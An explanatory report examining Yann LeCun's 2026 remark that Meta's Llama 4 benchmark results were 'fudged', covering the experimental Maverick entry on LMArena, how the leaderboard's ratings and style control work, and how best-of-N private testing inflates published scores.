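# LeCun's January 2026 statement that Meta's Llama 4 benchmark results were manipulated

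## What LeCun said about Llama 4 and the background needed to follow it

Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a Financial Times interview published on 2 January 2026 that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Llama 4 is a family of large language models, which are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to answer or continue the text a user gives them. Meta had released two of them, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025, along with their scores on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed tests or procedures for scoring and comparing AI models. Outside testers accused Meta of gaming the scores almost as soon as the models came out, nine months before LeCun's remark from inside the company.

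Melissa Heikkilä conducted the interview, which was headlined "LeCun: 'Intelligence really is about learning'" (Language Log, *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, 2026). Ars Technica reprinted it. The article is one of the newspaper's long interviews over a meal, and only a small part of it is about Llama 4. It also covers LeCun's early career, his disagreement with the field's direction and his new company.

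The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, a news report on the interview, quotes LeCun as saying "Results were fudged a little bit" and adds that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, a summary on a technology forum, includes the purpose: "to give better results". LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this", and "sidelined the entire GenAI organisation", the division that built Llama 4. He said many people had left and many of those still there would follow.

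Slashdot puts the clause about different models in quotation marks, as if LeCun had spoken it, but The Decoder paraphrases it. The clause may therefore be Heikkilä's condensation of a longer answer, so the plural "benchmarks" is weak evidence of his exact words, as is "models", where he might have said "versions". "Fudged" is more reliable because both outlets quote it.

It is also unclear what LeCun meant by "this" when he described Zuckerberg's loss of confidence. Slashdot ends the quotation at "involved" and adds "in the release" in its own words. Zuckerberg may have been angry about the scores in particular, or about a generally disappointing model whose scores were one embarrassment among several. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, allows either reading, placing the sidelining after both Llama 4's flop and the accusations of fudging.

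Retellings soon made the remark stronger and more detailed. Slashdot's headline uses "manipulation" and The Decoder's introduction uses "manipulated benchmarks", but neither outlet quotes LeCun using the word. The remio post *Yann LeCun Confirmed Meta Fudged Llama 4 Benchmarks* changes "benchmarks" to "tests" in the quotation and states as fact that Meta picked the best variant for each test and merged the scores into a single table. Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, an extract from a Fast Company article, says Meta's researchers used different versions of both Maverick and Scout. Neither The Decoder nor Slashdot attributes any of these details to LeCun.

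LeCun's admission itself is short. In the passages that The Decoder and Slashdot quote, he doesn't name a benchmark, a model version or an engineer, or give the size of any gain in points. His point is about which model produced which score. He doesn't allege that anyone invented a score or that the models were trained on the test questions (known as test-set contamination). To see why his point matters, a reader needs to know something about how developers make and test models.

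### Llama 4, checkpoints and benchmarks

According to Huang and Palazzolo's *Llama 4’s Rocky Debut*, Meta released Scout and Maverick on a Saturday, after snags slightly delayed the launch. Scout was for quick queries. Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* describes Maverick as Meta's efficient rival to better-known models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Both are open-weight models, meaning that Meta let people download the weights, modify them and run the models on their own machines. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a company keeps its weights private, customers can only send requests to its servers. Journalists often call open-weight models open source, but this is a looser use of the term because developers who publish weights commonly keep the training data private.

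Open weights make a developer's benchmark claims easier to check, because anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test on the released file. If an outsider gets a lower score, the outsider and the developer may have used different test settings, the outsider's software may run the model badly, or the developer may have tested something other than the released file.

That can happen because a developer rarely has just one model. Training takes weeks or months, and engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. Engineers then train copies of a checkpoint further, perhaps one on mathematics and another on friendly conversation, and save those as new checkpoints. The company may use the same product name for all of them internally, but they score differently on tests. Improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. For example, a copy that has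 learned to give long, chatty answers may do worse on a test that requires a single-letter answer. The developer releases a model by publishing one checkpoint, or a small number under separate names.

Most of the scores that developers publish come from standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with automatic marking. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and marks each answer by running the model's code on test cases. Because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, each is worth half a percentage point, and the standard error for a model that gets 70% right is about three points. Two checkpoints of equal ability can differ by that much through luck.

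On LMArena, a public leaderboard originally called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. From many such votes, the site computes a rating for each model, the Arena score, and ranks the models by it. No step checks whether an answer is correct. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the outcome depends on the people voting, who can judge in completely different ways. An Arena score therefore measures what the site's users like, which includes tone, length and layout as well as accuracy.

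People nonetheless call LMArena a benchmark, and Meta gave Maverick's Arena score in the same announcement as its standard benchmark scores. So "different benchmarks" in LeCun's remark could mean several standard benchmarks, or LMArena as opposed to all the standard ones.

Gizmodo notes that every AI company now publishes technical results with a major release. The results usually appear in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, with the developer's own model beside its competitors'. Readers assume that every score in a column belongs to the model named at the top. This is reasonable, because someone choosing a model wants to know whether the one that writes good code is also reliable on scientific questions, and only scores from a single model can show that. The assumption is even more reasonable for an open-weight release, because people download the model under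 the same name.

This convention allows exceptions. Developers often report separate scores for a basic version and a chat version, or for one model with more and with less computing time per answer, and few people mind if the scores are clearly labeled. Using different models for different benchmarks is misleading when readers can't tell which model produced which score.

### LeCun as a witness

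LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The award is often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science. LeCun founded FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review, and spent more than a decade at the company.

In November 2025, LeCun wrote on X that he had not worked on Llama, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025). He said that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first version, and that the GenAI organisation, a product division, built Llama 2, 3 and 4. His own contribution, he said, was to push for the open release of Llama 2. He had stopped leading FAIR in 2018 and had since worked on planning and on systems that learn from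 video.

LeCun's other statements are consistent about his role in Llama 4 but vary somewhat on the first Llama. The Decoder reports him as saying that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama came out. According to the summary of a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he had "zero technical influence on Llama".

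So he was probably not present when engineers ran the tests, and nothing that The Decoder or Slashdot quotes explains how he learned what they had done. Colleagues may have told him, or he may have heard it in discussions among Meta's leaders. He had taken part in such discussions before. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he described weekly leadership debates over whether to make Llama 2 open, in which he argued vehemently for release. But the accusation had been public since April 2025, and he may only have been conceding what the press had already reported. His remark is new evidence if he spoke from internal knowledge but adds much less if he was accepting the public account, and the quoted words are compatible with either.

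LeCun is a better witness to Zuckerberg's reaction, because the two men dealt with each other directly. At VivaTech, LeCun insisted that he was not bitter and that they were still on good terms.

He also had reasons to think poorly of the Llama effort and to say so. He regards large language models as a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence, and he was leaving to start a company on that premise, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). It aims to build "world models", systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan ahead, whereas a language model predicts the next word. Two weeks before the interview appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, before the company had launched. In March 2026 AMI Labs announced a first round of $1.03 billion at that valuation, as eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief,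 Launches $1B Startup* (2026) reports. The interview thus came out while he was raising money, or shortly after. The claim that a language-model team had to manipulate its results suits his pitch to investors that the approach is reaching its limits.

In the same interview, LeCun voiced personal grievances against the organisation he blames for Llama 4. Meta's 2025 reorganisation had made Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI, his manager. LeCun called Wang inexperienced and said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do. He also complained that Meta's product teams had passed over the "really cool stuff" his side had to offer and stuck to safe and proven methods.

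However, the remark is mild. Someone trying to damage the GenAI organisation would be unlikely to have said "a little bit". The remark also reflected poorly on Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist when the results came out, although his insistence that he had no part in Llama limits the damage to his own reputation. Marcus, who describes himself as a longstanding critic of LeCun, mostly took his side over the departure from Meta in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, but that doesn't independently support what LeCun said about the scores.

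On balance, LeCun's statement is decent evidence that something was wrong with the way Meta presented Llama 4 and that Zuckerberg reacted badly, but it tells us little about how any manipulation was done, because LeCun had no direct part in it and gave almost no detail.

LeCun does not seem to have given more detail since then. At VivaTech he spoke at length about why he left, saying that Meta had drawn FAIR into the short-term objectives of a new laboratory and that there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. French Tech Journal's report of his remarks does not mention benchmark scores. The summary of the May podcast covers his departure and his lack of influence on Llama, but not the scores. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, he was still explaining his exit in terms of world models and the limits of language models, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).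 None of this coverage contains a retraction or correction.

### Three readings of "different models for different benchmarks"

The phrase fits at least three accounts of what Meta did, which vary widely in seriousness. The next sections cover the evidence for each.

On the narrowest account, only the LMArena entry differed from the released model, and all the standard benchmark scores came from the released Maverick. Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena and announced its score of 1417, but offered a different version for download. "Different benchmarks" then means LMArena and all the others. If this is the whole story, Meta's announcement gave a false impression of how much people would like the downloadable model's answers, but its figures for science questions and programming were sound. LeCun would have been confirming what Heise and others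 had reported in April 2025.

A wider account adds that Meta may have privately tested many variants on LMArena under aliases before the release, then announced the score of the best one. This account also leaves the standard scores unaffected, but it makes the Arena score itself less reliable. Every rating contains some luck, and the highest of many ratings tends to contain a good deal of it, so the published score would probably overstate the performance of even the experimental version that earned it. LeCun's phrase fits this account less closely because all the variants competed on a single benchmark, although "to give better results" does describe the purpose.

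The gravest account concerns the table of standard benchmarks. Here Meta would have run several checkpoints through the tests and filled each row with the score of whichever checkpoint did best on it, all under one model's name. The effect is easy to see with two checkpoints and some invented figures:

| Benchmark | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Published column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 70 | 64 | 70 |
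| Programming | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Average | 54 | 55 | 58 |

Both scores in the last column are genuine, but no single model achieved both. Neither checkpoint averages more than 55, and anyone who downloads and tests one of them will get a lower score than the published figure on one of the two rows.

Picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark can never give a lower total than using one checkpoint throughout. Let s(c, b) be the score of checkpoint c on benchmark b. The published total is the sum of the best available score on each benchmark, Σ_b max_c s(c, b). An honest column would use one checkpoint throughout, so its total would be at most max_c Σ_b s(c, b). The published total equals this maximum only if one checkpoint comes top, or ties for top, on every benchmark, and is otherwise higher. The gap comes from real differences between checkpoints and from luck, which is not negligible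 on a test of 198 questions.

remio's post presents this last account as established fact. LeCun's phrase, taken literally, does suit it, with several models matched to several benchmarks. But the phrase also suits the narrowest account, with two models and two kinds of benchmark, and if the clause is Heikkilä's paraphrase, its grammar cannot settle the matter. Nor do the accounts exclude one another: Meta could have selected its LMArena entry from many variants and also assembled its table from several checkpoints.

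They lead to different expectations about the file Meta released. If only the LMArena entry was unusual, outsiders who run the standard benchmarks on the released Maverick should get roughly Meta's numbers, allowing for differences in settings and software. If the rows came from different checkpoints, outsiders should match Meta on some benchmarks and fall clearly short on others, however carefully they copy its method.

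## The version of Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena

This is the narrowest of these accounts and the best documented, because Meta and LMArena both confirmed its main facts within days of the release. Meta entered a version of Maverick on LMArena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, where it came second. The downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, came 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. The remaining dispute is whether Meta gave readers fair warning that the two versions differed.

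### What Meta disclosed on 5 April

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025), opens with a list of takeaways. According to one of them, Maverick beats GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and offers a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", in support of which the announcement cites "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". ELO is Meta's name for the Arena score, after a chess rating system, and models with higher scores win more of their match-ups. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of the GenAI organisation, repeated the claim almost word for word in a launch post, which Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, copied to his blog.

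Meta made a second disclosure in the small print of a chart, describing the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality" (quoted in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025).

A careful reader could therefore learn that the score belonged to an experimental version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. But Meta didn't say in the announcement that the downloadable Maverick was a different model, and only the word "experimental" hints at it. Other details suggest that the two were the same. The sentence presents the score as evidence of how good Maverick is for its price, and two takeaways later Meta invites people to download Maverick "today". The phrase "chat version" gives little warning either, because developers commonly publish both a base version of a model, which simply continues a text, and a chat version, which they have trained further to follow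 instructions. The downloadable Maverick came in a chat version too, and Meta's announcement calls the result of its training a "general-purpose chat model".

Testers soon found that the experimental version wrote at great length, which further weakens the claim about cost. Companies that host language models charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so an answer five times as long costs about five times as much in output charges. Even if the experimental version cost the same per token as the released Maverick, voters were judging answers that would have cost more to produce.

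Some people misread the announcement. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* says that Maverick itself scored 1417, placing second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of Grok 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Willison, who follows model releases closely, made the same mistake. He told The Verge that the second-place ranking had really impressed him and added, "I'm kicking myself for not reading the small print."

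### How outsiders noticed

Maverick's high ranking looked surprising because the model uses relatively little computation, with only 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights active for each token. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that many people tested Maverick because it ranked above models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which Beebom describes as much larger. They found it weaker than Meta's figures had suggested, particularly at programming.

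The version of Maverick on LMArena also gave longer answers and used more emojis than the one people had downloaded. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), first published on 7 April, reports that several testers saw large differences between Maverick's performance on LMArena and elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt that Meta recommended. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and can change the model's tone considerably. Since using Meta's recommended prompt did not remove the difference, the two versions probably had different weights, although Meta could also have used a different prompt on LMArena.

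Researchers reread Meta's documents and found small print about the LMArena version of Maverick. The Verge credits the news site TechCrunch with reporting it first. By Monday the story had spread widely.

Al-Dahle offered another explanation for the uneven results people were getting. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that the public implementations would take several days to get "dialed in". This could explain why Maverick did worse at one hosting company than at another, since each runs the weights on its own software. But it could not fully explain the gap between LMArena and everywhere else, because Meta had said in its announcement that the LMArena score came from an experimental version.

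The Decoder also reported how experimental Maverick ranked under style control, an alternative LMArena ranking that tries to separate the content of an answer from its length and formatting. The model fell from second place to fifth, and its score fell from 1417 to 1307. The drop in score means little in itself, because the adjustment changes other models' scores too. The fall of three places is more informative, and it is fairly small. Either the experimental version had real strengths besides its style, or the adjustment missed some of what voters liked, such as flattery and jokes.

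### LMArena's statement and the votes it released

LMArena responded in a statement on X, which Willison's blog dates to 1:26 a.m. on 8 April. The Verge places it two days after the release, which would be 7 April. Time zones probably explain the difference.

Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have been more open about the experimental entry being "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies, add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard and publish more than 2,000 head-to-head results. Beebom also quotes LMArena as saying that style and tone had been "an important factor".

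LMArena thus confirmed that Meta had tuned its entry for the quality the leaderboard rewards. Several news reports called LMArena's statement an apology. Willison called it a "pseudo-apology" later that month, and LMArena does blame Meta in the passage he quotes.

Each published result contains a user's request, the two models' answers and the user's choice. In an update of 9 April, The Decoder found that Meta's entry consistently produced longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark.

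The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. His review of the release, *llama does not look good 4 anything*, described the answers that voters had chosen as "absurdly obnoxious and bad". A reader commenting on his Substack wrote that a typical answer began by praising the user, with a phrase such as "That's a very insightful question!" It often ran to 1,000 words or more even when the question was simple, with emojis, numbered lists, bold type and labored jokes. The user might have to read 500 words before reaching the actual answer to the question.

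The commenter suspected that the padding hid the model's mistakes. A voter would notice "4+4=9" at the start of an answer, but might miss it in the middle of a long text. The commenter linked to an image as an example of people preferring a wrong answer in this style to a correct one in ordinary prose. Beebom's reporter, who also read through the results, was baffled that users consistently chose answers that were often incorrect and far too long.

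These readers already had reason to suspect the model, and anyone who searches 2,000 answers for bad ones will find some. None of them counted how often the winning answer was wrong, so the evidence that voters regularly rewarded errors is anecdotal. The evidence that the entry had an unusual style is strong, because LMArena, The Decoder and the model's critics all describe that style in similar terms.

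The published results also suggest, in Meta's favor, that the 1417 score came from real users who preferred these answers. None of the critics here produced evidence of fake votes. Mowshowitz distinguished between tuning a version to do well on LMArena and "actual outright cheating". He thought the tuning had clearly happened and was an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. But he left open whether Meta had aimed at LMArena's rankings or at a similar ranking process of its own. He opened a prediction market, where people could bet on whether Meta had cheated outright, and expected that nobody would ever know for sure.

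### The released Maverick's rank

By Friday 11 April, LMArena had ranked the downloadable version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it stood below rivals such as GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* points out that most of the models ahead of it were not new. The Decoder reported in an update on 12 April that it ranked 32nd.

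A gap of thirty places on LMArena can exaggerate the difference between two models. The Decoder noted that neighboring models often had very close scores, so a modest loss of points could drop a model many places. It also noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were widely used. The experimental Maverick's second place and the released version's 32nd place were not rankings of their overall capability.

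The two versions of Maverick presumably shared most of their training and differed mainly in the final tuning. If so, the gap between their ranks shows roughly how much that tuning helped with LMArena's voters. The experimental version's fifth place under style control is also unlikely to be due to greater knowledge or better reasoning. More probably, voters liked other features of its style that the adjustment for length and formatting didn't account for.

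The released version's position on LMArena did not recover after it was first ranked, less than a week after the launch. Interviewing Zuckerberg at the end of April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the released Maverick was ranked 35th. Al-Dahle's point about faulty implementations could in principle also apply to the first ranking, but by the time of the interview hosting companies had had more than three weeks to correct their software, and Zuckerberg did not blame a software fault in his reply.

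### Meta's replies

Meta first replied through a spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, in an emailed statement that The Verge added to its report on 7 April. "We experiment with all types of custom variants," Gabriel wrote. She described the LMArena entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". She added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it.

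The reply confirms that Meta had used a different version, but doesn't explain why it had advertised the score of a model it was not releasing, or why it had not released that model. The word "also" suggests that Meta had built a version for chat and then found that it happened to do well on the leaderboard.

Three weeks later, Zuckerberg spoke more frankly in an interview that Patel published on 29 April under the title *Mark Zuckerberg*. Patel asked about an impression that the best open models were falling further behind the best closed ones, and mentioned Maverick's rank. Zuckerberg replied that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable". He said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that "could be way at the top", and that the version Meta released "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

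"For that" most naturally refers to reaching the top of LMArena. By Zuckerberg's account, then, the high rank was the purpose of the tuning, or at least a result that Meta's engineers knew how to produce. This is hard to reconcile with Gabriel's suggestion that the entry was a chat experiment that also did well. Zuckerberg was speaking off the cuff, and by "could be" he may have meant only what was possible, not the purpose of the actual entry. But he was explaining why the released model ranked so much lower, so he was almost certainly talking about the version that scored 1417.

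He presented this as a reason to distrust the leaderboard, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model but was not near the top. He said Meta had found that optimizing too much for such benchmarks "has led us astray" and had not produced the product people used most or liked best, so it now judged its models mainly by what users of its Meta AI assistant wanted. This may explain why Meta released a different version from the one it entered. If it thought tuning for LMArena made a worse product, it had good reason to leave that tuning out of the model it gave to developers. But the same reasoning counts against advertising the score, which Meta had cited earlier that month as evidence of Maverick's value for money, without warning that the leaderboard was easy to game.

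Zuckerberg also told Patel that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases. LeCun's later account, that Zuckerberg was "really upset," is very different, although executives seldom criticize a new product in an interview meant to promote it.

By the end of April 2025, the public knew that Meta had used one version of Maverick on LMArena and released another, and Zuckerberg had said how easy the tuning was. Willison was quoting the remark on his blog by 1 May. LeCun's statement in the Financial Times came eight months later. If he meant only the LMArena entry, he was repeating what his own chief executive had already acknowledged. He also used the same verb as Malik (2025), whose *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* accused the company on 8 April 2025 of "fudging the facts" over the same entry. "Fudge" is too common a word to show where LeCun got his information, but the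 coincidence shows how closely his complaint matches the one outsiders had already made.

### The case for and against Meta

Meta has a fair defense against the charge of breaking LMArena's rules. The Verge found that Meta's actions were not explicitly against them, and Heise noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions. The entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena's statement refers to Meta's "interpretation" of its policy and to what LMArena expected, and LMArena promised to update the policy. Both the wording and the promise suggest that the rule was unclear.

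The same mismatch could have occurred with other developers' models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of LMArena that also counted 27 private Meta variants before the Llama 4 release, found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public. The Decoder thought it likely that other developers optimized for the benchmark in similar ways. LMArena shares some of the responsibility because it ran the leaderboard, listed Meta's entry, and had rules that did not stop developers from submitting one version and selling or releasing another. At the end of April, LMArena said that it published only the score of the model a developer released publicly (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*), although it had not done that with Maverick at the launch.

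Another argument in Meta's favor, hinted at in Gabriel's statement, is that developers can modify an open-weight model, so a score from a specially tuned version might show what they could achieve by training Maverick further. Meta could legitimately have reported such a score if it had explained that this was what the score meant and had given developers either the tuned weights or instructions for reproducing them. Instead, it released the weights of the ordinary version and left developers to work out the tuning themselves.

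The defense of Meta is much weaker on whether it misled readers than on whether it broke a rule. Someone deciding whether to download Maverick needed to know that the downloadable model had not earned the advertised score and might do far worse. Heise observed that Meta did not tell them. The label "experimental chat version" was accurate but did not make this clear, and Meta used it in a sentence promoting the downloadable model. Meta could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence of explanation, or by also entering the released Maverick on LMArena and publishing both scores.

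The score was of no use to the people Meta was addressing. Willison called it "completely worthless to me", because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Meta's staff may have thought the label was enough and not intended to deceive anyone. But they had tuned one version for conversation and chosen to release another, so they had good reason to expect the two to perform differently with voters. Although each statement in the announcement about the LMArena score was literally true, the announcement was misleading on a point that mattered, and "fudged a little bit" is a fair description of that.

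## How LMArena ratings are computed and how private testing can raise them

Maverick's score of 1417 could be due to voters liking the model, luck, or both. How much luck could explain depends on how LMArena turns votes into ratings, how much those ratings vary by chance, and how many versions Meta tested before it published one score.

### From votes to ratings

LMArena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a battle, and a visitor who can't choose between them may declare a tie. Ranking models simply by the share of battles they win would ignore the strength of their opponents, as Singh and colleagues explain. A mediocre model that mostly met weak opponents would rank too high.

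LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rate players of sports and video games. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has an even chance. If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so A's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. Small leads mean very little:

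| A's lead in points | A's expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In practice, LMArena works backwards from the votes to the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the research group that launched the leaderboard, explains the method. For each battle, the data record which model was on the left, which was on the right and which won. A logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the regression can estimate the gap between A and C even if they never faced each other, provided that visitors keep making much the same kinds of requests.

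Predicted win rates depend only on the gaps between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave those win rates unchanged, so a rating of 1417 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings.

Each rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks slowly as votes come in. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and just over 6 after 3,000. LMArena accounts for this by setting a model's rank at one plus the number of models rated higher by more than the margin of error, so several models can share a rank.

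When LMArena first ranked the downloadable release of Maverick in April 2025, its rating was roughly 1270, about 145 points below the experimental version's 1417. By the formula, voters would prefer the experimental version in about 70% of direct battles between the two. Any gap between 120 and 170 points gives a win rate between 67% and 73%, so the fall from second place to 32nd corresponds to a clear but far from unanimous preference.

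### How style control works

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The method keeps the regression and adds four measures of how the two answers in a battle differ: their length, and their numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. On the scale of natural logarithms, the prediction becomes:

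log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give to that difference. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the weight on length accounts for that advantage, and a model that wins mainly by writing at length gets a lower β.

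To compare the lengths of two responses, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the total length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as almost no difference (0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (0.33). It then normalizes the result.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS normalized in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points, enough to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

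The Decoder reported that the experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth under these controls. The drop was probably this small because voters also liked features of its style that the four measures miss. LMArena, now called Arena, later found some support for this in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. A Google model sorted the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these additions, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in rank, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

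Tone affected the votes considerably. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They even lost narrowly to very negative answers, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy it.

Neither adjustment fully separates style from content, because both rely on votes people happened to cast rather than on an experiment comparing the same answer in two styles. LMSYS notes that, on a reasoning problem, a worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. In that case, controlling for length removes credit the model deserved. Similarly, cheerful answers may win partly because better models happen to be more cheerful. The experimental Maverick's fall in rank is good evidence that style helped it, but can't reliably establish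 how many of its points came from style.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. It raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model under different names. They have the same true rating, but each copy gets different voters, requests and opponents, so its measured rating comes out somewhat too high or too low. Each copy has about an even chance of scoring below the true rating. The chance that all 27 do is one half to the 27th power, or less than one in 100 million, so the highest measured rating is almost certainly too high.

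Singh and colleagues prove the general result. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that the highest of N independent scores falls below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to be large, and its expected value is greater unless the test has no random error.

The size of the effect depends on the error in each score. If every rating has a 95% interval of ±20 points, the standard deviation is about 10. With normally distributed errors, the highest of 27 scores for copies of the same model is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, so the developer would publish a rating about 20 points too high from luck alone. Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. Two copies add about 6 points on average, ten add 15, and fifty add 22.

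A 20-point gain from luck cannot account for the 145-point gap between the two versions of Maverick, since it is only about a seventh as large. By the standard error formula, intervals of ±20 points correspond to about 1,200 votes per version. LMArena normally waited for 2,000 votes at the time before announcing a score, which lowers the expected gain from luck to about 16 points. To gain 145 points by luck from 27 identical versions, Meta would have needed ratings based on only about two dozen votes each.

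The rest of the gap must come from real differences in how much voters liked the two versions. Tuning for conversation is the obvious cause, since Meta acknowledged it and Zuckerberg described it as easy. But Meta may also have produced several tuned versions that voters liked to different degrees and picked the favorite, which would also be selection, but based on a real difference. The two published ratings are not enough to separate the effect of tuning in general from the effect of choosing the best of several tuned versions.

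### Counting Meta's private variants

Singh and colleagues released their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They used records of about two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Those records did not include privately tested models, because LMArena leaves them out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them on the live site.

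"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses data from 5,864 battles that a program collected between January and March 2025, at roughly 150 a day. In most of them, the program asked both anonymous models "Who are you?", saved the replies, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should have had little effect on the ratings.

The authors traced 64 private models to ten developers but could not identify who made another 14. They attributed 27 to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. A smaller sample of about 500 battles from LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images contained another 16 from Meta, bringing the company's total to 43. The true number could be higher, since the sampling may have missed variants that appeared rarely.

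A model's description of its own origins is imperfect evidence. Two of Nvidia's private models replied that they were Llama Nemotron, which Nvidia built on Meta's Llama, and several of LMArena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The authors assigned these correctly, but they could have counted another company's modified copy of Llama as Meta's. The evidence is weakest for seven variants named "unicorn-engine", which gave only 18 identifying replies in total. The replies that the paper prints for these variants mention Llama but don't state who trained the model. Without these variants, Meta's total would be 20, which is still twice Google's. The evidence is much stronger for many of the others. The variant kronus, for example, gave 73 identifying replies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* alleges several errors in the paper, but none in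 the count of Meta's variants.

The replies also suggest that the variants differed noticeably. In the paper's examples, kronus and polus answered the question about their identity in four words. A variant called spider praised the question as "refreshingly direct", promised "No fluff", and then wrote well over 100 words about its name and training. The experimental Maverick answered voters in a style much like spider's. This shows that Meta was trying that style on the leaderboard alongside a much terser one, though it doesn't show that spider was the version Meta eventually entered.

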